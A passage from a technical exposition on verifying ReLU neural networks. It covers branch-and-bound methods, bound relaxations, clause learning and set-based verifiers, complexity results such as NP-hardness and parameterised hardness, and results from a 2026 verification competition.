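y ≤ 2 − 2x + β(x − 1/2).

With β = 2, the right-hand side is 1 for every x. In the inactive case, y = 2x, and adding 2(1/2 − x) gives 1 again. The output therefore never exceeds 1 in either case.

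The program optimises β together with α. Wang and colleagues proved that the best values give the same bound as the linear program over the triangles if the limits L and U stay fixed. Improving those limits during the optimisation can tighten the bound further. Once the program has split every unstable neuron, the bound is exact, so the method is complete.

A verifier can process far more cases when its bounds are quick to compute. Wang and colleagues tested 100 robustness properties of a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with a limit of one hour each. An older verifier, which solved a linear program for every case, averaged 2,368 seconds and timed out on 36 per cent. With the same rule for choosing neurons, β-CROWN averaged 226 seconds and timed out on 6 per cent. It examined about 510,000 cases per property, compared with about 1,000 for the older verifier.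 *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that a GPU can bound thousands of these cases in one batch.

A verifier can split the input region instead of a neuron. Splitting the tent map's input range at 1/2 makes the second neuron inactive on one half and active on the other, so here the two kinds of split coincide. In general, an input split narrows every interval in the network, which shrinks the triangles and fixes some neurons' phases, though not necessarily that of a chosen neuron. The pieces are still boxes, so ordinary bound propagation works on them without β. Input splitting also works for curved activation functions, which have no phases to fix.

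Input splitting suits networks with few inputs and large input regions, such as the five-input ACAS Xu networks or controllers for physical systems. According to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), the verifier can process tens of thousands of input boxes at once. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so image classifiers, with their thousands of inputs, need neuron splitting. Neuron splitting works best when the region is small, as in local robustness, because many neurons then keep the same phase across the whole region.

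### Where relaxation stalls

The triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for the tent map because the map's graph bends only once. Its bounds can be loose for other functions, and two neurons are enough to show this. Let x lie between −1 and 1, let p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(−x), and let the output be h = p − q − x. If x is positive, p = x and q = 0, and if x is negative, p = 0 and q = −x. Either way, h is 0.

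The relaxation has a separate triangle for each neuron, and nothing in it relates p to q. At x = 0, the relaxation allows p = 1/2 and q = 0, which makes h equal to 1/2. No choice of α can remove this error, because the point lies inside both triangles. A split on either neuron removes the error because it fixes the sign of x, which determines the phase of both neurons.

With n such pairs, each with its own input, the sum of their outputs is still always 0, but the relaxation only proves that it is at most n/2. Each split lowers this bound by 1/2. To prove that the sum stays below 0.4, a verifier that splits neurons has to split every pair in every branch, which makes 2^n cases, or more than a million for twenty pairs. In deep networks, the errors also compound, because loose bounds in one layer leave more neurons unstable in the next and make their triangles larger.

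Wang and colleagues compared verifiers on 1,000 images, using a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. Bound propagation without splitting proved robustness for 15.8 per cent of the images. PRIMA, which uses relaxations that cover several neurons jointly, reached 59.8 per cent, and β-CROWN with splitting reached 72.7 per cent. Attacks had shown that no verifier could exceed 73.2 per cent. More computing time would not have helped bound propagation without splitting, because it had already produced its final bound.

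Cutting planes reduce the need to split. A cutting plane is an extra linear inequality that every real run of the network satisfies but some points of the relaxation do not. For the pair of neurons, the cutting plane p − q ≤ x immediately lowers the bound on h to 0, and n such cuts settle the sum that would otherwise need 2^n cases. Useful cuts are hard to find in a large network. α,β-CROWN has two methods for this: GCP-CROWN, which can use cuts produced by a mixed-integer solver, and BICCOS, which derives cuts from cases that the search has already refuted. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that BICCOS raised the number of properties proved on the oval22 image benchmark from 20 to 25, out of at most 29 that could be true.

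### Clipping away what is already proved

Zhou and colleagues' own method uses bounds that fail to prove a property over the whole input range. Suppose a verifier wants to prove that the tent map's output is at most 1 and has only the poor choice α = 0, which gives y ≤ 2x. This bound reaches 2, so an ordinary verifier would discard it and split. But the bound proves the property for every x up to 1/2, so the verifier can clip the range to the inputs from 1/2 to 1. The second neuron is always active there, so y = 2 − 2x ≤ 1, and the proof needs neither a search for a better α nor a split.

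With several inputs, the unproved part is usually a box with a corner cut off at an angle. Zhou and colleagues handle this with either relaxed clipping, which finds the smallest box around what is left and recomputes all the neurons' bounds on it, or complete clipping, which uses the slanted boundary directly to bound individual neurons. For example, if two inputs between 0 and 1 must add up to at least 1.5, the smallest box has both inputs between 0.5 and 1. On that box, the lower bound for a neuron that adds the two inputs is 1. Complete clipping gives the correct minimum of 1.5 but takes more computation.

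Both methods avoid a general linear programming solver. For a single slanted boundary, complete clipping optimises only one number, however many inputs there are, and it handles several boundaries one after another. In a comparison inside the same verifier, a round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, while Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when stopped after ten iterations.

The table shows the number of cases and the total time on three benchmarks that α,β-CROWN solves by splitting inputs. The lsnc benchmark concerns the stability of neural controllers.

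| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Relaxed and complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 142.3 million cases, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million, 281 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 1.5 million, 169 s |
| NN4Sys | 4.4 million, 1,581 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

The number of cases fell most on lsnc, by 96 per cent, but the time fell by only 27 per cent because each remaining case took longer. On NN4Sys, complete clipping nearly doubled the time. All versions proved the same number of properties, apart from one extra on ACAS Xu.

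Clipping made a larger difference on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues tried to prove that controllers for simulated quadrotors were stable over a large range of states, with a limit of three days per problem. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN timed out on both quadrotor problems. Relaxed clipping solved one in 58 hours, and complete clipping solved it in 22. Only complete clipping solved the other, after checking 1.5 billion cases in 29 hours.

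For image networks, where the verifier splits neurons, each split also cuts the input region and so provides a boundary for clipping. Adding clipping to BICCOS raised the number of properties proved from 121 to 131 on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, where at most 168 could be true, and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet, where at most 157 could be true. These gains are modest, but they add to those from the cutting planes BICCOS already used.

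### Choosing the next neuron

Every split is equally useful in the example with n pairs, but in a trained network, splitting some neurons affects the bound much more than splitting others. A bad choice near the start doubles the work below it in the search tree.

BaBSR, a common rule, quickly estimates how much splitting each unstable neuron would improve the bound. Filtered smart branching (FSB) takes the few neurons with the best estimates, computes bounds for both phases of each, and picks the neuron with the largest improvement. On the CIFAR-10 network above, switching from BaBSR to FSB cut β-CROWN's average number of cases from 510,000 to 208,000 and its average time from 226 seconds to 118.

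*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea by simulating more than one split ahead. The method selects 10 or 15 candidates with a simple rule that takes little computation. For each candidate, it tries both phases, splits on a second neuron in both cases, and scores the four results. This takes a lot of computation, so the verifier does it only for the first five levels or rounds of splitting and then returns to its usual rule.

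In Marabou, the score depends on how many other neurons a split fixes. If it fixes *a* neurons in one case and *b* in the other, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that fixes 9 and 1 scores about 0.8, while one that fixes 5 and 5 scores about 2.3. The formula favours balanced splits because a lopsided one leaves one case almost as hard as the original problem.

The verifier can also use simulated splits to prove facts that remain useful if it chooses another neuron to split. If a neuron's input is at least 0 in both cases of a split, it is at least 0 everywhere, so the neuron is active and the verifier never has to split it. Marabou uses these facts, but the α,β-CROWN version does not, because tightening the limits on a neuron can change the slope of its line and make later bounds looser.

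Davis and colleagues report that lookahead solved up to 57 per cent more problems. That figure comes from running Marabou on the NAP benchmark, whose properties cover broad input regions defined by patterns of active neurons. With BaBSR as the base rule and a 30-minute limit, lookahead raised the number solved from 30 to 47 out of 235, but it solved only 36 at four of the other depths they tried. With Marabou's own rule, lookahead raised the number solved from 19 to 24 on NAP and from 82 to 94 on NN4Sys. On four networks for handwritten digits, with 500 problems each, the change ranged from three fewer solved to eleven more.

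The gains in α,β-CROWN were smaller, probably because its usual rule, FSB, already looks one split ahead. Across six image benchmarks, lookahead solved two more problems. On problems that needed branch and bound, it was 15 to 24 per cent faster on average. Lookahead can waste time on easy problems. One NAP query went from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds in Marabou, while a hard NN4Sys query went from 538 seconds to 66.

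### Learning from failed cases

Ordinary branch and bound does not record why a case failed, so if two phases are incompatible, it may run into the same conflict in thousands of branches. Modern SAT solvers avoid this repetition through conflict-driven clause learning. When a combination of choices fails, the solver works out which choices caused the failure and adds a rule, called a clause, that forbids making those choices together.

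*A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2023) presents NeuralSAT, a verifier built on this technique. It represents each neuron's phase as a true-or-false variable. A SAT solver proposes phases, while bound propagation and linear programming check whether they are compatible with the network and the query.

Their example has two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between −2 and 2, and two hidden neurons:

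- c = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
- d = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is y = −c + d − 1, and the query asks whether y can be positive. The first bound, y ≤ 1, does not rule this out. NeuralSAT tries making d inactive, which gives y ≤ −1. This contradicts y > 0, so it learns the clause "d is active" and returns to the start. With d active, the new bounds show that the input to c is at least 0.5, so c must be active. Both phases are fixed, and linear programming finds no solution. The learned clause leaves no alternative to try, so the query is unsatisfiable.

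In larger networks, clauses also let the solver undo several decisions at once. If the last of eight nested splits reveals a conflict that the fifth caused, the solver can skip the other phases of the sixth, seventh and eighth. Reluplex already did this, but Duong and colleagues argue that it gave up most of the benefit of clause learning by handling ReLUs inside its simplex procedure instead of exposing the phases to the SAT solver.

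NeuralSAT also restarts when a search takes too long. It discards its decisions but keeps the learned clauses, so the next attempt can explore the neurons in a different order without revisiting combinations it has already ruled out. Duong and colleagues tested this on 60 difficult CIFAR problems with a limit of 30 minutes each. Restarts raised the number solved from 38 to 58. Both versions learned clauses, so the experiment measures the benefit of adding restarts to clause learning, not the benefit of clause learning itself.

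They also point out that a clause about c neurons in a network with n neurons rules out 2^(n−c) combinations of phases. In their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average clause involved 16 neurons, so it ruled out 2^62448 combinations, which is only one in every 65,536. Clauses save a lot of work when they apply to the part of the search that the solver is about to explore.

### Carrying sets through the layers

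Other verifiers compute the set of possible outputs directly. They start with the set of allowed inputs, pass it through the network layer by layer, and check whether the final set contains a forbidden output. The main question is how to represent the sets.

A zonotope is a centre point plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. The tent map's input range is x = 1/2 + e/2, where e varies from −1 to 1. The second neuron receives e/2. To stay within this format, the verifier encloses the neuron's output between two parallel lines by writing b = e/4 + 1/8 + e′/8, where e′ is a new number between −1 and 1. The network's output is then

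y = 2x − 4b = (1 + e) − (e + 1/2 + e′/2) = 1/2 − e′/2,

which again ranges exactly from 0 to 1. The two occurrences of e cancel because the zonotope, unlike a pair of intervals, records that both neurons depend on the same input. The parallel lines form a larger region than the triangle, so the results are often looser on other networks.

A star set adds linear inequalities that the numbers must satisfy, so it can represent the cut-off shapes that splitting a neuron produces. For the tent map, a verifier can divide the input into two stars, one with x ≤ 1/2 and one with x ≥ 1/2, and process each exactly. Doing this for every unstable neuron gives the exact output set, but the number of stars grows.

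Kaulen and colleagues describe CORA and PyRAT as based on zonotopes, and nnenum and NNV as based on star sets. These tools also use methods from the other families. PyRAT uses branch and bound, on the inputs for small problems and on the neurons for larger ones. NNV first looks for a counterexample by simulation, then tries coarse sets, and computes exact ones only if necessary. The exact sets also let it return every counterexample instead of just one. For the tent map and the query y ≥ 3/4, the counterexamples would be the interval from 3/8 to 5/8.

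## How hard the problem is in theory

Every complete method described so far can take exponential time on some networks. Deciding whether some input satisfies a query about a ReLU network is NP-complete, which suggests that this is unavoidable.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly, where "short" and "quickly" mean polynomial in the size of the problem. The classic example is Boolean satisfiability, where the certificate is a list of variable values that makes the formula true. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP.

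A "satisfiable" answer comes with a short certificate, but researchers do not expect every "unsatisfiable" answer to have one. This is consistent with the earlier observation that written proofs of unsatisfiability can grow exponentially.

### A short certificate for every counterexample

In their 2017 proof, Katz and colleagues used the obvious certificate, the counterexample itself. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a gap in that argument. An input is a list of real numbers, and the proof did not show that whenever a counterexample exists, one can be written with reasonably few digits.

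Sälzer and Lange instead use the neurons' phases as the certificate, which takes one bit per ReLU. Fixing the phases leaves a linear program, so checking the certificate takes polynomial time. For the tent map and the query y ≥ 3/4, the certificate "first neuron active, second inactive" leaves the conditions 0 ≤ x ≤ 1/2 and 2x ≥ 3/4, which every x from 3/8 to 1/2 satisfies.

The longer version of Sälzer and Lange's article also closes the gap in the argument of Katz and colleagues. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with only polynomially many digits, so if there is a counterexample, there is a short one. They add that an "or" in the property doesn't change the result, because the certificate can also record which alternative holds.

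By the same reasoning, if the number of unstable neurons, u, never exceeds some fixed limit, a solver can try all 2^u certificates in polynomial time, however many inputs and stable neurons the network has.

### A Boolean formula inside a network

One can prove that the problem is NP-hard by showing how to turn any 3-SAT formula into a query about a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins up to three literals by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation. Deciding whether such a formula can be true is NP-complete.

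Suppose the formula has v variables and c clauses. The network gets one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. The literal "not p" becomes 1 − p. For each clause, one neuron computes

ReLU(1 − sum of the clause's literals).

When every input is 0 or 1, the neuron outputs 0 if at least one literal is 1, because the sum is then at least 1, and it outputs 1 otherwise. It therefore outputs 0 exactly when the clause is true.

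The inputs could still be fractions. Linear inequalities joined by "and" cannot prevent this, because if they allow both 0 and 1, they also allow every value in between. The tent map f can prevent it, since on the range from 0 to 1 its output is 0 only at the two ends. The network therefore also applies f to each input, and outputs the sum of all the clause neurons and tent maps. The query is whether this output can be 0 or less.

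None of the terms can be negative, so the output is 0 only if every term is 0. The tent maps then force every input to be 0 or 1, and the clause neurons force every clause to be true. Conversely, if some assignment makes the formula true, the corresponding inputs give an output of 0. The query is therefore satisfiable exactly when the formula is.

Take the formula "(p or q) and (not p or q) and (not p or not q)". Its three clause neurons simplify to

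ReLU(1 − p − q), ReLU(p − q) and ReLU(p + q − 1).

| p | q | Clause neurons | Tent maps | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |

The only solution is p = 0 and q = 1, which is also the only assignment that makes the formula true. The last row shows why the tent maps are necessary: at one half each, the clause neurons alone would accept the input. If we add the clause "p or not q", no assignment makes all four clauses true. All four clause neurons still output 0 at the midpoint, but with the tent maps included, the network's output is never below 1. (With only two literals per clause, fast algorithms exist for the formula itself. The hardness comes from clauses with three.)

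The construction uses one hidden neuron per clause and two per tent map, for a total of c + 2v, or seven for the formula in the table. Kaulen and colleagues describe the networks in the competition's SAT ReLU benchmark as having v inputs, one hidden layer of the same size, and two outputs. The query requires the first output to be at least 1, which happens at 0/1 inputs that satisfy the formula, and the second to be at most 0, which rules out fractional inputs. Our network fits this pattern if its first output is 1 minus the sum of the clause neurons and its second is the sum of the tent maps.

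The benchmark has 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable random formulas with 2 to 100 variables. It is meant to find bugs in verifiers, since the correct answers are known in advance.

Writing down the network takes about as long as writing down the formula, so a verifier that always finished in polynomial time would solve 3-SAT, and every other problem in NP, in polynomial time.

### How simple a hard network can be

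The hardness proof also needed a repair. Katz and colleagues had tried to exclude fractions with the function

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1),

where ε is a small number. They claimed that its output lies between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1. But for ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both ReLUs output 0, so the function accepts the midpoint. Sälzer and Lange point out that it accepts every x from 0 to 1. They replace it with

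ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2,

which on this range is the tent map multiplied by −1/2. It has the advantage of being 0 only at 0 and 1 among *all* real numbers, so the query needs no bounds on the inputs. Katz and colleagues repaired their hardness proof in a different way in a later version of their article. Nobody had seriously doubted the theorem, but the flaws had been in print for several years.

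Sälzer and Lange then looked for restrictions that might make the problem easy. It remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if every inequality in the query involves only a single input or the output. The same is true if all weights and biases come from a set of three numbers: 0, any one positive number and any one negative number. The problem also stays NP-hard if each ReLU has only one incoming connection, as long as the network may also contain neurons without an activation function. Almost any practical architecture therefore includes hard cases, and a polynomial-time verifier would need to exploit some other property of the networks.

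### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every complete verifier is slow on some networks. However, the proof uses networks constructed to encode Boolean formulas, and training on photographs or flight data might never produce similar ones.

Smoothed analysis examines whether networks are hard to verify only because of exact coincidences among their weights, in which case a little random noise would make them easy. An adversary picks the worst instance, random noise changes its numbers slightly, and the analysis measures the average running time over the noise. Smoothed analysis helped explain why the simplex method is fast in practice despite its exponential worst case.

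Noise does not help in the same way for ReLU networks, according to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026). The result covers networks whose weights and biases start between −1 and 1, with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2^−11 (about 0.0005) added to each. Even with this noise, no sound and complete verifier runs in polynomial time on average for every starting network, unless randomised algorithms can solve all of NP in polynomial time, which most researchers think is impossible.

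Soltanalian's proof of this starts from a theorem by Johan Håstad that it is NP-hard even to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all be true together from formulas in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. The construction from the previous pages would not be enough, because an unsatisfiable formula may have an assignment that makes only one clause false, and in a large network, small errors in thousands of weights could outweigh the effect of that clause.

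A network with four ReLUs per clause turns this difference into a gap between outputs. Its maximum output is (c − s)/3, where s is the smallest possible number of false clauses. The maximum is therefore c/3 for the first kind of formula and at most 0.3c for the second. The gap and the total effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, but at this noise level the probability that the noise closes the gap is at most e^(−c/8). For 64 clauses, that bound is about one in 3,000.

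Verification can therefore remain hard after small changes to a network. The result still concerns only networks close to one that an adversary chose, and Soltanalian states that it does not show that typical trained networks are hard. Theory has so far provided little evidence on that question, so the evidence has to come from measurements.

### Inputs, depth and width

We can, however, use theory to identify which features of a network increase the worst-case solving time. One is the number of unstable neurons, u, because a solver may have to solve 2^u linear programs, one for each combination of phases. But many of these combinations never occur for any input, so a solver could instead list only the linear pieces that the network has.

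With d inputs, each neuron in the first hidden layer switches phase along a flat boundary in the input space. If the layer has n neurons, these boundaries divide the space into at most about n^d regions. A second layer of the same width can divide each region into up to about n^d smaller ones. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that lists all the regions and solves a linear program on each. With h hidden layers, its running time is n^(hd) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the network.

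For an ACAS Xu network, which has five inputs and six layers of 50 neurons, the formula gives 50^30, or about 10^51, regions, compared with 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of phases. Both are far too many to check one by one, yet Reluplex averaged only about 1,240 splits on property 3. These are worst-case bounds and are useless for predicting how many splits a solver will need.

If d and h are fixed, n^(hd) is a polynomial in n, but its exponent grows with every additional input. A better algorithm might have a running time like 2^d · n³, where the exponent of n does not depend on d. It would be practical for networks with few inputs, however wide they were. In parameterised complexity theory, a problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable.

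Froese and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the exponent in the running time of verification must grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, d, for any fixed number of hidden layers. Their main assumption is the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. In this sense, listing all the network's linear regions is essentially optimal. This result answered a question posed as an open problem in 2025. They also place verification in a hierarchy of classes, W[1], W[2] and so on, that are thought to be increasingly hard. Verifying a network with h hidden layers is W[h]-hard in the number of inputs, so the proven hardness rises by one level with each added layer.

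The 3-SAT construction cannot prove this because it needs a separate input for every variable. Froese and colleagues start from a graph problem instead. Each node has one of k colours, and the question is whether one can pick a node of each colour so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. Their network has only k inputs, one for each colour, and the value of each input selects a node of that colour.

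The construction gives every node a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have the same sum. With the numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8, for instance, a sum of 5 can only come from 1 and 4. For every node, the network contains a narrow spike that reaches 1 when an input equals the node's number. Each spike is a thin copy of the tent map, with a third ReLU that keeps it at 0 on the far side. Other spikes reach 1 when two inputs add up to the sum for a pair of connected nodes. For three colours there are three inputs and three pairs of colours, so the output can reach 6 if a suitable triple of nodes exists. Otherwise it never exceeds 5.

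The problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited, according to Froese and colleagues. It is also NP-hard with one hidden layer if the number of inputs is unlimited. The region-listing algorithm runs in polynomial time only when both numbers are small. In the cGAN benchmark, the image generator reduces the number of inputs, d, to five, but its own layers add to h, which offsets part of the reduction in the exponent.

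Froese and colleagues show that approximating a network's maximum output within any constant factor is also NP-hard, because even a very rough approximation would be enough to tell whether the maximum is positive. A polynomial-time relaxation may give tight bounds on many networks, but if P ≠ NP, it cannot guarantee a bound within even a factor of a thousand of the true maximum.

### Uncertain weights and curved activations

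The ReLUs make the ordinary query hard. If every neuron used the identity function instead, the whole network would be a single linear formula and the query would be a linear program.

This changes when the weights are uncertain as well as the input. An engineer may know each weight only to within some tolerance and ask whether any weights in that range could violate the property. In a network with two layers, first-layer weights are multiplied by second-layer weights, so the query contains products of unknowns even if the input is fixed. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that verification with uncertain weights is complete for a class called ∃ℝ, even for identity networks and arbitrarily tight tolerances. This means it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∃ℝ includes all of NP and is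 probably larger.

Curved activation functions raise the more basic question of whether any algorithm can settle every query. The sigmoid, σ(z) = e^z/(e^z + 1), contains an exponential. In the 1950s, Alfred Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. He had already found such an algorithm for statements without the exponential.

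*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects the two questions. One direction is simple. An algorithm for Tarski's problem could verify every network with sigmoid (σ) or hyperbolic tangent (tanh) activations, because both functions can be expressed in Tarski's language. The equation y = σ(x) is equivalent to (e^x + 1)·y = e^x, and tanh can be rewritten in a similar way.

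The other direction is more surprising, because a network can only multiply its values by constants, while Tarski's language allows any two unknowns to be multiplied. Isac and colleagues get around this with logarithms. They allow a third activation function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), and observe that for x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x.

A query can express the inverses of sigmoid and tanh by requiring a number a with σ(a) = x and a number b with tanh(b) = x. It can then express multiplication through logarithms, since ln p + ln q = ln(pq). Together with a known theorem about a restricted form of the exponential, this is enough to express every statement in Tarski's problem. A complete verifier for networks that mix ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU would therefore solve Tarski's problem.

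Tarski's problem was still open when Isac and colleagues wrote in 2023. Their equivalence result depends on NLReLU, which few networks use, so it does not rule out a complete verifier for sigmoid networks even if Tarski's problem has a negative answer. Earlier work had shown that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer.

In practice, the difficulty appears when a property holds with no margin. For example, σ(x) + σ(−x) equals 1 for every x. A verifier that encloses each of the two curves separately, as in branch and bound, always gets an upper bound slightly above 1, however finely it divides the inputs. It can prove that the sum is at most 1.001, but it will never finish proving that the sum is at most 1. Allowing a small error in the output avoids this problem, and Isac and colleagues cite a proof that verification is then NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks.

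### Rounded numbers and graphs

A quantised network stores numbers in fewer bits than usual, often eight each. It has finitely many possible inputs, so a verifier could in principle try them all, which makes the problem decidable.

Verifying a quantised network can be harder than verifying one with real numbers. Isac and colleagues report that Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić showed the problem to be PSPACE-hard for bit-vector specifications. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP and is thought to be much larger. Bit-vector specifications can refer to the individual bits of a number, which linear inequalities cannot, so some of the extra difficulty may come from the properties rather than from the rounding. If the numbers are short and the property consists of linear inequalities, the problem is still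 in NP, because a counterexample is a short certificate that can be checked by running the network.

For graph neural networks, rounding has the opposite effect and makes verification possible. These networks take a graph as input, such as a map of power plants and the substations connected to them. In each layer, every node updates its numbers using the sum of its neighbours' numbers. A property might require the network to classify every plant with more than a thousand users as essential. The property must hold for graphs of every size, so there is no fixed list of inputs to search. Verification is undecidable for some graph neural networks that use exact numbers.

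*Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (Chernobrovkin, Sälzer and colleagues, 2025) studies quantised graph neural networks, in which each node has only finitely many possible states. If nodes receive information only from their neighbours, verification is PSPACE-complete. Many graph networks also have a global readout, which gives every node a sum over the whole graph. With a readout, finding a graph that satisfies a query is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is defined like NP but allows exponentially long certificates, and it is provably larger than NP. This problem therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P = NP.

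Chernobrovkin and colleagues also built a prototype that searches for counterexamples only among graphs with up to a chosen number of nodes. This limit makes the problem NP-complete again. Any counterexample the prototype finds disproves the property, but if it finds none among graphs of up to ten nodes, the property may still fail on a graph with eleven.

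## How solver cost grows in practice

The ACAS Xu networks provide the longest record of how verifiers have improved on trained networks. Ladner and colleagues report that the original experiments took between seconds and days per problem and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 problems. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, solved them all, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47.

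Reluplex averaged 2.7 hours on the property 1 problems it finished. Judging by their order, the first 45 ACAS Xu problems in the 2026 results are probably property 1 on the 45 networks. PyRAT took between one and three seconds on each, not counting start-up time. That is several thousand times faster, partly because of newer hardware. Splitting is still necessary. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then bound propagation without splitting, solved only 92 of the 186 problems.

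### The competition results

The 2026 competition compared 13 tools. Whoever proposes a benchmark, which is a set of related problems, also sets its time limits, which should total at most six hours. Each team chooses one of three rented machines that cost the same. One has 64 virtual processors and no GPU, and the other two each have fewer processors and a GPU. Ten of the 13 tools ran on the same GPU machine.

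The teams vote on the benchmarks. The 24 benchmarks that at least half the teams supported formed the regular track, with 3,373 problems, and six more formed an extended track. Within each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool gets 100, so a benchmark with 12 problems counts as much as safeNLP, which has 1,080. A tool whose penalties exceed its points gets 0. Tools that answer within the time limit get no extra points for speed.

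| Tool (2026, regular track) | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

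SuperSimple found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27 per cent as many proofs. Most of the computing effort therefore goes into proving true properties, which also accounts for most of the difference between tools.

Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It combines known techniques, such as zonotopes, mixed-integer programming and optimised slopes, with a branch-and-bound solver its developers call "maybe new". Vibecheck came within 3 per cent of the winning score.

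The 2025 competition used the same machines and scoring for seven tools, with 16 benchmarks in the regular track and nine in the extended track. Kaulen and colleagues give scores of 1566.9 for α,β-CROWN, 1430.2 for NeuralSAT and 1228.4 for PyRAT. Of about 2,700 problems in the regular track, these tools solved 2,575, 2,437 and 2,092. The total scores of the two years are not comparable because the number of benchmarks changed, but individual benchmarks offer a rough comparison. This table shows how many problems α,β-CROWN solved:

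| Benchmark | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 129 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet | 175 of 200 | 177 of 200 |
| Vision transformers | 125 of 200 | 123 of 200 |
| YOLO | 61 of 72 | 66 of 72 |
| Power grid (ml4acopf) | 63 of 69 | 68 of 69 |

Many benchmarks draw their problems at random, so small changes in results mean little. The organisers would like to add benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year.

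The results also depend on who chose the problems. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026, and most teams tune their tools to each benchmark. A user with a new network and no tuning experience will probably get worse results than the winners did.

### Parameter count is a poor guide

A network's parameters are its weights and biases, and their number is the usual measure of its size. It says little about how hard the network is to verify, as three benchmarks from 2026 show:

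| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | α,β-CROWN solved | Other tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | Vibecheck 16, PyRAT 15, NeuralSAT 15 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | Vibecheck 111, PyRAT 70, NeuralSAT 63 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | Vibecheck 80, NNV 9, PyRAT 8 |

VGG16, an image classifier, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet four tools solved at least 15 of its 18 problems. Some of these problems let every pixel vary, and others let only one vary. A single pixel affects only nearby neurons in the first layer, so most of the network's early computation stays fixed.

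In the vision transformer problems, every pixel value can change by up to 1/255. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, but, as discussed below, there are reasons to doubt that result.

LSNC-ReLU has the smallest networks of the three, but most tools failed on it. Its problems concern whether a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 true properties, while NNV and PyRAT found only counterexamples.

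These solve rates depend on time limits and problem selection as well as difficulty. The time limit averaged 20 minutes per problem for VGG16, 100 seconds for the transformers and less than half a minute for LSNC-ReLU. The transformer benchmark also excluded images that simple bound propagation could already verify. Even so, nobody could have predicted these results from the parameter counts.

### What makes a query expensive

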